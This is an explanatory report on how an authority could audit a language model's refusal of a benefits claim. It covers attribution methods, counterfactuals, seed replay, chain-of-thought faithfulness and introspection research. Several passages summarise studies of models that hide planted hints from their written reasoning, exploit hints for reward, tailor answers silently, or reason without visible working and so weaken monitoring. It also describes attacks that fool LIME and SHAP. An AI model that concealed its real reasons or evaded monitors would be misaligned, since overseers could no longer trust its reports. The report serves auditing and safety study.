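Cryptographers want to prove that a model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate, based on published timings for a model with 13 billion parameters, that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Most such systems also replace floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, which creates the same problem as testing the wrong copy. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles models of up to 70 billion parameters by proving a random selection of layers, but its whole-number version agreed with the reference model on the most probable token only about 85% of the time. A valid proof about that version could therefore apply to a different answer from the one the customer received.

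*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves sampled parts of the ordinary floating-point computation and allows for rounding at each step. In tests on five models, the system rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication. A proof for a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took about seven and a half minutes on a GPU, and an ordinary processor can check such a proof in a fraction of a second. Song has not yet shown that this faster version protects the provider's secrets.

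Under the default guarantee, a proof would still pass if the provider skipped just under half of the computation in each category or replaced just under half of the tokens. Lowering the limit to 10% multiplies the resources needed for a proof by 6.6. Even then, if the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before its label, someone could change "eligible" to "not eligible" without exceeding the limit. Song's system therefore can't certify the one token that decided the case, though it would catch a provider that ran a cheaper model for the whole answer.

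Trusted hardware is closer to everyday use. Some recent NVIDIA chips can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement of which software and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. The customer has to trust the chip maker and needs published fingerprints of the approved software and weights to compare with the signed statement. If the approved software includes the step that picks tokens, the statement also covers hidden changes to the logits.

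For a past refusal without such a statement, the most direct check is to give an independent expert access to the provider's system. Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access programmes for serious incidents, including visits to the developer's premises. The expert could load the recorded version, run the applicant's request and compare the logits with any the provider saved, without the weights leaving the building.

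## Explaining an output by what went in

Once the authority can rerun the serving model, or a close enough copy, it can find out which parts of the applicant's input mattered. It can give each part a share of the credit for the output, which researchers call feature attribution, or look for a change in the input that would have changed the output. Most of these methods need only inputs and outputs, so they also work on a rented model.

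### Sharing out the credit

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a shared cost among the players who caused it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes how to apply this to models, with inputs as the players and the model's score as the cost.

Suppose a fraud-scoring model gives an applicant a score of 0.9 based on two inputs, the cash she deposited last year and the number of times she changed address. To measure how much one input adds to the score, an analyst needs to score the case without it. The model can't run on an empty field, so the analyst fills in a reference value, called a baseline, such as zero or the average for all applicants.

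| Inputs left at her real values | Score with a baseline of zero | Score with an average baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their real values, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The formula amounts to switching the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what i adds. Two inputs have only two orders, so with a baseline of zero:

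A = ½ (0.5 − 0.3) + ½ (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35

B = ½ (0.4 − 0.3) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25

The shares add up to 0.6, the difference between her score and the baseline score. On their own, A adds 0.2 and B adds 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally. The equal split is a fairness rule that the analyst would apply however the model combined the two inputs.

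With the average baseline, A gets 0.10 and B gets 0.30, so the order of importance reverses for the same applicant, model and score. Both answers are correct, because the zero baseline compares her with someone who has no deposits and never moved, while the average baseline compares her with a typical applicant. A list of shares therefore means little without its baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that zero can be an arbitrary value, and that an average baseline gives no credit to any input that is average. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tables of personal data rarely have a neutral reference point.

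Some versions avoid a fixed baseline and average the model's scores over real people who match the applicant on the inputs in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can credit an input the model never uses, because it is correlated with one the model does use. Their diabetes model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but all seven still got a share of the credit. An applicant who saw such a share next to "sex" might wrongly conclude that the model had used it. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the baseline version, which always gives unused inputs zero, though someone still has to choose the baseline.

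Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing the values exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. SHAP, the most popular tool, usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

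### Surrogates and gradients

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complex one near a single case. LIME, the best-known method of this type, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the complex model's scores for them and fits a linear formula to those scores. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. They describe the surrogate, so they explain the complex model only as well as the surrogate fits it near that case.

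Integrated gradients uses the model's gradient, the rate at which the score changes when someone nudges one input. The gradient at the case itself can mislead, because a score may have levelled off after an input raised it a long way. The method therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the case x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × average of ∂f/∂x(i) along the line

These shares also add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. Computing them requires the weights, which a customer renting a model doesn't have. The method doesn't work for decision trees, because their scores move in jumps.

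### Passages in a language model's context

For a language model, the inputs can be words, sentences or whole documents. An analyst can delete a passage and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. AttriBoT approximates this drop for each passage, while ContextCite deletes random combinations of passages and fits a linear surrogate to the results. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested these and two similar methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. ContextCite predicted the effect of deletions well, scoring between 0.77 and 0.97 on three sets of questions and news articles, where 1 is perfect.

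But a passage can matter to an answer even if deleting it changes nothing. If the benefits model learned the savings limit in training, it can apply the limit whether or not the rule is in the prompt, and the rule gets a share near zero. To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained models on documents that they also supplied as context. The rankings of passages before and after training had an overlap of only 0.34 to 0.56 out of 1. They also tried to use the shares to tell which passages the model had trained on, and the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

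A low share can therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. A high share is easier to interpret because it shows that the answer depended on the passage. The authority can also edit the rule instead of deleting it. If it raises the savings limit in the prompt and the label changes accordingly, the model was using the limit from the prompt.

When a model writes out its reasoning before the label, an input can affect the label indirectly. The savings figure may lead the model to write "above the limit", and that phrase may then lead to the refusal. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises the common practice of adding up the prompt's direct influence on each token of the answer, because it misses influence that passes through text the model wrote earlier. The paper's method, CAGE, also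 traces this indirect influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead measures how much each sentence of the written reasoning contributed to the final response.

### When the shares mislead

A positive share doesn't reliably mean that raising the input would raise the score, and a share of zero doesn't reliably mean that the input doesn't matter, though people often read shares this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any method whose shares add up to the difference from the baseline and which treats inputs separately when the model does. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions.

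A model with one input shows why, because its single share has to equal the whole difference from the baseline. If the fraud score is 0.9 at the applicant's deposits and 0.3 at the baseline of zero deposits, the share is 0.6, whether the score is rising, falling or flat around the amount she deposited. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in an input, there are models that respond in those two ways and give that input the same share, so the share doesn't show which model one has. In the worst case, a test based on the share alone does no better than random guessing.

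The proof assumes that the model can behave in almost any way on inputs away from the one being explained, as neural networks can, and that the baseline lies partly outside the range of changes in question. It doesn't apply to linear models. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer.

A worst-case theorem might not be informative about the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small networks on each of five tables and three sets of images. They used the shares to predict whether raising an input would raise the score and whether the score was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images.

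Defenders can reply that Shapley values were never meant to predict what happens when an input changes, and that they correctly do what they were meant to do, which is to divide a difference in output among the inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes this point about SHAP while proving another negative result. If two inputs are closely correlated, such as income and rent, one training run may produce a model that relies on income and another an equally good model that relies on rent. No ranking of the inputs can then be complete, true to each model and stable from one model to the next. The result assumes that such equally good models exist. It matters less to a refused applicant, because only one model made the decision in her case.

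The defence of SHAP is fair, but it leaves unanswered the applicant's question of what would have happened if her file had been different. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a score is sensitive to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the score can't change too steeply. One run is enough if the authority only wants to know whether €500 less in savings would have changed a label chosen without sampling.

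Different methods often give different answers about the same case. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement. In interviews for the study, 84% of practitioners said they had met the problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. Disagreement doesn't prove that any particular method is wrong, because methods with different baselines make different comparisons, but it lets an operator try several and publish the result it likes best. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, but methods that agree can still be misleading.

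An operator can also build a model to deceive these methods. LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial cases, which often don't look like real people. The attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) therefore uses a biased model for cases that look real and a harmless one for the rest. In the paper's experiment, the biased model relied on race alone, yet race disappeared from LIME's explanations and was largely hidden in SHAP's.

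The attack requires an operator that intends to deceive and an auditor who sees only the model's answers. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated it on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that were substantially better at exposing the bias. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that such deception remains possible as long as auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model. An auditor who can read the serving code has a good chance of finding the switch between the two models. Even without the code, an auditor could change only the race in a real person's record. The altered record would still look real, so the biased model should answer it and reveal the bias.

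### Changes that would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. The EU Court of Justice suggested this type of answer in the Dun & Bradstreet case. There are usually many such changes. A refused borrower might have been accepted if they earned €40,000 more and were ten years older, or if they earned the same and were 45 years older. The first change is smaller overall, but the second alters only one fact.

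*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan if she had earned up to 10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but the lender does not tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

Hinns and colleagues found such selective reporting hard to detect, even for an auditor who has the lender's code. In one test on census data, the lender claimed always to report the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that involved sex, marital status or family relationship. An audit of ten cases found nothing wrong, while an audit of 100 found eight where a better explanation existed. The search for counterfactuals also involves chance, which gives a dishonest lender an excuse.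 In 25 of 100 paired runs, the search that avoided sensitive facts produced explanations with fewer changes on average than the unrestricted search. Hinns and colleagues therefore prefer requiring a fixed, reproducible procedure to relying on auditors to catch cheating afterwards. A regulator worried about sex discrimination can also skip the search and rerun the model on each refused file with the recorded sex changed.

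A counterfactual can be true without describing any mechanism, because it only compares two runs of the model. Two models that give the same output for every input share all their counterfactuals, even if they compute those outputs differently. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates explanations of language models by how well they predict behaviour on edited prompts. For example, if misleading parameter names caused Google's Gemma model to make a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The paper automates the search for such explanations and defines them as claims about behaviour, not about the model's internal computation or training data.

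Testing one fact at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the benefits model refuses anyone whose savings exceed the limit and anyone with a missing document, and both apply to the applicant. Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither seems to matter. Their effect appears only when the test changes both together.

The smallest change that reverses a decision leaves the case just past the threshold, where numerical differences between copies of a model matter most. The authority should therefore search for this change on the same set-up that serves the model, or report a change large enough to move the case well past the threshold.

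### Holding the random draw fixed

If a model samples its output, the same prompt can give different results. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of asking GPT-2, an early language model, for "a horrible short story about a dog". Most of the stories are negative, but some are positive. The paper therefore looks for the smallest set of words in the prompt that accounts for the negative tendency, rather than a change that reverses the tone of one particular story.

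The benefits applicant might still want to know whether lower savings would have changed the result of her own run. Her refusal had a probability of 55%. Suppose lower savings would have reduced that to 40%. A new run on the changed form can't settle the question, because it would use a new random number. If the authority logged the original number, 0.31, it can reuse it and find that she would still have been refused, because 0.31 is below 0.40. If the number had been 0.50, she would have been found eligible. If nobody logged the number, the refusal shows that it was below 0.55, so the chance that she would still have been refused is 0.40/0.55, or about 73%.

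Reusing the seed isn't enough for longer texts, because an edit can change the number of tokens and so give later tokens the wrong random numbers. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, so they save the state of the random number generator at every token. Their sampler, like many serving programs, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, a method called Gumbel-max.

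In one test by Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue from there. With new random numbers, the text diverged from the original within a few words. With the random numbers saved from the first run, the next sentence stayed the same, but the text diverged early in the one after it, and Maeve got a happy ending. Since the random numbers were the same as in the first run, the new name must have caused the change in the story.

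The technique depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose the benefits model can also write "refer", and the probabilities are 50% for "not eligible", 20% for "refer" and 30% for "eligible". With lower savings, they would be 30% for "not eligible", 20% for "refer" and 50% for "eligible". The draw was 0.40, so the applicant was refused. If the sampler orders the labels as listed here, the same draw now falls on "refer". If "eligible" comes before "refer", it falls on "eligible". Both samplers give each label the same probability, so no number of test runs could show which answer is right. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the same general point in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They also show how to work back from a text to random numbers that could have produced it, but this too requires assuming a particular sampler.

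Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel-max because it keeps the original token unless another token has become more probable relative to it. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) objects that Gumbel-max also favours some outcomes without any basis in the original run. The paper proposes an account that doesn't depend on the sampler and estimates the answer from repeated runs.

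The objection is strong when nobody knows which sampler ran. If the operator recorded it, the question is what that software would have done, and no assumption is needed. The sampler also affects how well a replay tolerates small numerical differences. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) reused the same random numbers on two set-ups that differed slightly in their BF16 arithmetic. The sampled tokens differed 3.7% of the time when the sampler laid the probabilities end to end, and 1.6% of the time with Gumbel-max. Even so, an answer that depends on the order of labels in software is of little use to the applicant, who can learn more about the effect of her savings from the change from 55% to 40%.

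### Tracing an output to training data

The model's training data also went into the output, in a sense, and influence functions are used to identify which documents mattered. They estimate how an output would change if the developer removed one document and retrained the model, because retraining for every document would take far too much computation. They assume that training reached a true minimum of the error, which is rarely the case for neural networks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of changing the data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the estimates by training small models with and without the sentences that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The documents with the highest scores were relevant on average, but they did not always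 contain the fact or pattern. For larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they cite earlier work in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) attributes part of the error to redundancy, since removing one of many documents that state the same fact changes little. Plain text matching, which looks for documents that share words with the output, has been better at finding documents that state a fact. A match proves that the text was available to learn from, but not that the model learned the fact there. Both methods require the training data, which the benefits authority doesn't have if it rents its model.

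## Asking the model: written reasoning and follow-up answers

An official at the benefits authority could also ask the model itself. Two kinds of text can look like a language model's own explanation, and people often confuse them. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this reasoning can help cause the label. If the official asks "Why did you refuse her?" after the model has produced the label, the model runs a new computation over the transcript, so its reply played no part in the refusal.

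Even reasoning that caused the label can be a poor account of it. Suppose the invented model writes "her documents look unreliable" and then "not eligible". The applicant's postcode may have led the model to write that sentence, which may then have led it to the label. An investigator therefore has to check both whether the text affected the label and whether it left out something else that did.

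### Planting a hint

Researchers can test what written reasoning leaves out by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint favouring a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on it. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning did so.

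Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was the first option. The models then favoured the first option on new questions but never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning.

Those models had no special training in reasoning, but in 2025 Anthropic repeated the test on two that did. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, and unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When a model learned in training to exploit a hint for reward, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

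Young's own rates are higher, from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model and 69.7% overall. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Acknowledgement rates also varied by type of hint. The rate was 79.4% for a hint from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

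The acknowledgement rate also depends on how acknowledgement is judged. For the professor hints, the judge found it in 53.9% of cases, while a method that began with a keyword search found it in 97.3%. The two methods differ in how they count reasoning that names the professor but then argues for the answer on other grounds.

In some cases where the model didn't acknowledge the hint, the hint may not have influenced its answer. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and even at temperature 0 a second run can give a different answer by chance. One of Young's hints added no text and only moved the wrong answer to first place, and it changed just 186 answers. Chance therefore can't explain much of the 10,276 cases, though it could explain a noticeable part of the 650 in which the hint was a supposed earlier answer.

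A newer test is closer to how a benefits model works, because it varies where the information comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open models for their views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's leaning, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some prompts stated the leaning outright, and others only implied it through raw material such as emails. Among the answers that followed the leaning, they counted those whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

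All 15 models stated this less often when the same text came through a tool instead of the user's message, and less often when the leaning was only implied. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Gema and colleagues then told the models to name the source of every relevant fact and explain how it shaped the answer. They measured silent tailoring, the share of all answers that followed the leaning without saying so. The instruction narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between tool and message for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring to the user's own message increased.

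These results are a warning for benefits models, which may receive much of an applicant's file through a tool. But the results concern a user's opinions, not facts the model is supposed to use. Written reasoning about a benefits claim will probably mention savings, because the rules do. It is more likely to omit a name or district that the model happens to see in the file.

Hint tests select cases where something improper changed the answer, so low scores on them don't mean that most reasoning is false. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints and found rates of up to 13% among production models. The rate was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the model that acknowledged a quarter of the hints in Anthropic's test.

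The authority can run a similar test on the applicant's own file. If changing the postcode changes the label, but the original reasoning never mentions the postcode, the reasoning left out a cause in her case, regardless of how often the model's reasoning does this on average.

### Deleting and altering steps

Hint tests show what the written reasoning leaves out. Researchers test whether the model used the reasoning it did write by changing that reasoning and letting the model finish. Lanham and colleagues, whose experiments Young summarises, cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. The model was using a step if a mistake inserted there carries through to the answer, and it didn't need most of the reasoning if the answer stays the same without it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

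*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the individual reasoning steps that made a difference to a model's answer. The model answered 100 questions with and without a cue that suggested an answer. It switched to the suggested answer in 58 cases, had already chosen that answer without the cue in 37, and resisted the cue in five. The cue sharply reduced the number of steps that mattered, even in the 37 cases where the answer stayed the same. So a model can give the same answer with step-by-step reasoning in two runs, but depend on that reasoning much less in one of them. In the five cases where the model resisted the cue, the number of important steps hardly changed, but five cases are too few to prove much.

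For the benefits refusal, an investigator could take the recorded reasoning that comes before the sentence "her documents look unreliable" and have the serving model continue it 100 times with that sentence added and 100 times without it. If 95 runs end in a refusal with the sentence and 50 without, the sentence affected the outcome. If the numbers are equal, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have written the same thought again in other words, so the investigator has to read the continuations as well as count the refusals.

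### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Critics say a model's written reasoning can be readable and sensible and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Young warns that people who monitor this reasoning may get a false sense of security.

Defenders of reading a model's reasoning think it is useful even when the reasoning is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI laboratories, accepts that readers will miss some misbehaviour, but recommends reading the reasoning alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. The main argument is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if a problem needs enough steps, the model has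 to write down intermediate results, which people can then read.

The argument is sound, but it covers fewer tasks as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

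Developers expect this to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also make it better at controlling what its reasoning contains. But training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. However, reasoning such as "This one is a clear refusal" can predict a label well without giving the reason for it.

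The argument from difficulty barely applies to the benefits label. Comparing savings with a limit takes a person seconds, so a current model can settle the label without writing anything. Gema and colleagues' results also suggest that reading a model's reasoning adds little to detection when the influence is subtle. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers tailored to the user's leanings. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rank the tailored one higher 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning accounted for less than 2 percentage points of that.

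Critics are right that the authority can't simply copy the model's written reasoning into its letter as the reason for the refusal. That reasoning is still a good guide to what to test. If savings appear in it as the deciding factor, an official can change the savings figure and run the form again.

### What a later answer can reach

Asking a program to explain itself is an old idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that could display the rule it had just applied. A language model has no such rule to display, but it can draw on more than the words of the transcript when it answers a follow-up question.

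The server sends the model the earlier text along with the new question. The system either reuses cached internal values for the earlier text or computes them again. Each position in the text draws only on the positions before it, so the new question doesn't change those values, and the model can use them when it answers. In principle, the model could report something about how it processed the application that no one could learn from reading the transcript, which researchers call privileged access.

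*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) showed that a model can use these earlier values. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into an answer by Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. Lindsey then added an internal pattern that stands for "bread" to the values computed before the word appeared, and the model accepted the word as intended. The transcript was the same both times, so the reply must have depended on the internal values. The second reply was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

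A follow-up question can't recover everything that decided a refusal. The model's internal values contain no record of the random draw, so if the odds were 55 to 45, the applicant can't learn from a follow-up answer that chance settled her case. A model that has produced "not eligible" will probably give a reason anyway. A different model may also answer the question, because the authority has since replaced the original or a router picks another one, and that model would then be commenting on text it didn't produce.

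Recomputed values may also differ from the originals. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found systematic differences between cached and recomputed values in 16-bit arithmetic, even with the same model, input and hardware. If an official asks a week later, the system will almost certainly have to recompute the values, perhaps on another type of chip. In a close case, the new values may favour "eligible" when the label in the transcript is "not eligible". The model would then be explaining a label that its current computation doesn't support.

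### Experiments on introspection

Lindsey's main experiment measured how well models report their internal states when the right answer is known. To get a pattern for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's internal values on a prompt about that word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's internal values while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. A reply counted as a success only if it reported the injection before mentioning the word and identified the word correctly. Lindsey stresses that models usually fail this test. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

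In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the official's. They added the pattern only while the model processed an earlier turn, removed it, and then asked the model about it. A model with 32 billion parameters gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. On a larger model from another company, the same explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An official therefore can't assume that improving the wording of a question will make the answer more accurate.

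It isn't clear that these replies amount to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its internal values. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, which suggests that they respond to anything unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models could detect an injection but made up the concept, most often guessing "apple" when they were wrong. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did better when it chose from a list of nine concepts. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

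Training helps a great deal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may add a mechanism specific to the task. But even a perfect score would not help the applicant much, because detecting a pattern a researcher inserted differs from knowing which fact in a file was decisive.

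### Training models to explain their own answers

Other researchers train models on questions closer to hers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) taught models to describe, among other things, which parts of an input influenced an output, using results from existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even if the other model was more capable. This suggests that models have some privileged access to their own computations.

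*Would this change your answer?* checked models' predictions about their own behaviour against reruns. In one example, Google's Gemma made a coding error in 26 of 30 runs with the original parameter names and in 1 of 30 after the names changed. The researchers trained models on thousands of such experiments. Each model saw its own transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change its behaviour. The trained models improved substantially, including on types of prompt they hadn't trained on, but they did not clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts as an outsider. When the researchers trained two models on data about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The paper therefore found no evidence of privileged access.

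Free-form explanations did worse than yes-or-no predictions. After training, the larger of two models correctly attributed its answer to a planted cue 68% of the time, up from 59%, while the smaller didn't improve. On more varied cases, explanations given after training helped weak models predict what the explained model would do, but misled strong models with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An official who receives such an explanation has the same problem, because wrong explanations sound as precise as correct ones.

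The wider evidence is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites two experiments with differing results. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. In the other, models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

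The authority doesn't have to wait for researchers to settle this, because it can test any cause given in the model's answer by rerunning the form. A follow-up answer is most useful when nobody knows what to test, because it may suggest a cause the official hadn't considered.

### When the provider shows only a summary

All these checks on written reasoning require the original text. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* notes that some providers, including OpenAI, hide the full text from users. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects that users tend to see only a sanitised summary, and argues that outside auditors also need the original to evaluate a model after its release.

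The final answer is a poor substitute for the written reasoning because it often omits acknowledgements that the reasoning contains. In Young's tests, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The acknowledgement appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

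These figures are for final answers. A careful summary of the reasoning might preserve what the answer leaves out, but nobody can check that without the original. The experiments on single steps also need the original. The model did not use the summary to produce the label, so deleting a sentence from the summary and running the model again would not show whether that step affected the label.

An investigator could ask the model to reason in its visible answer instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared visible and hidden reasoning in six models and found consistent differences, such as how much the model backtracked and checked its work. For some models, one or two such features were enough to tell the two kinds apart more than 90% of the time. The visible reasoning would also be newly generated, so it would not be the text that led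 to the applicant's refusal.

A provider can keep the original reasoning without publishing it. If the provider considers the text a trade secret, it can submit the text to the regulator or court, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling provides. The authority should settle this in its contract before the first refusal.

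## Tracing the computation inside the model

Reruns can show that the benefits applicant's postcode changed her label, and the model's written reasoning may give a reason, but neither establishes whether the model used the postcode to check a residence rule or as a sign of a failed claim. Answering that requires examining the values the model computes between the form and the label, which are long lists of numbers with no stated meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what these numbers represent and which of them produced the output.

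### Activation patching

An activation is a number or list of numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. In activation patching, an investigator runs a model on two texts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the second run finish. If the output changes, the information at that place affected it. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) describe a related family of methods as surgery, in which the researcher replaces internal values with values from another prompt or layer.

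Suppose that with the applicant's real postcode, the logit for "not eligible" is 2 above the logit for "eligible", and with a neighbouring postcode it is 2 below. The investigator runs the real form again but replaces the values at the postcode, in layer 10, with those from the altered form. The logit for "not eligible" now ends up 1.2 below the other. The patch moved the margin by 3.2 out of a possible 4, so it reproduced 80% of the effect of changing the postcode:

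(2 − (−1.2)) / (2 − (−2)) = 0.8

Repeating this at other layers and positions shows where the information travels. For example, it might stay at the postcode until layer 14 and then move to the last position, just before the label. The method needs no second network, and it tests the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

But the map shows where the information is, not what the model does with it. The same route could carry a residence check or a learned link to failed claims. A patch that changes nothing is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the patched information, because the model may have the same information somewhere else. For example, if the form names the applicant's town, the model can still work out her district after a patch at the postcode. A patched run also mixes values from two texts, so the model may be processing a combination that no real form would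 produce.

### Features and the replacement model

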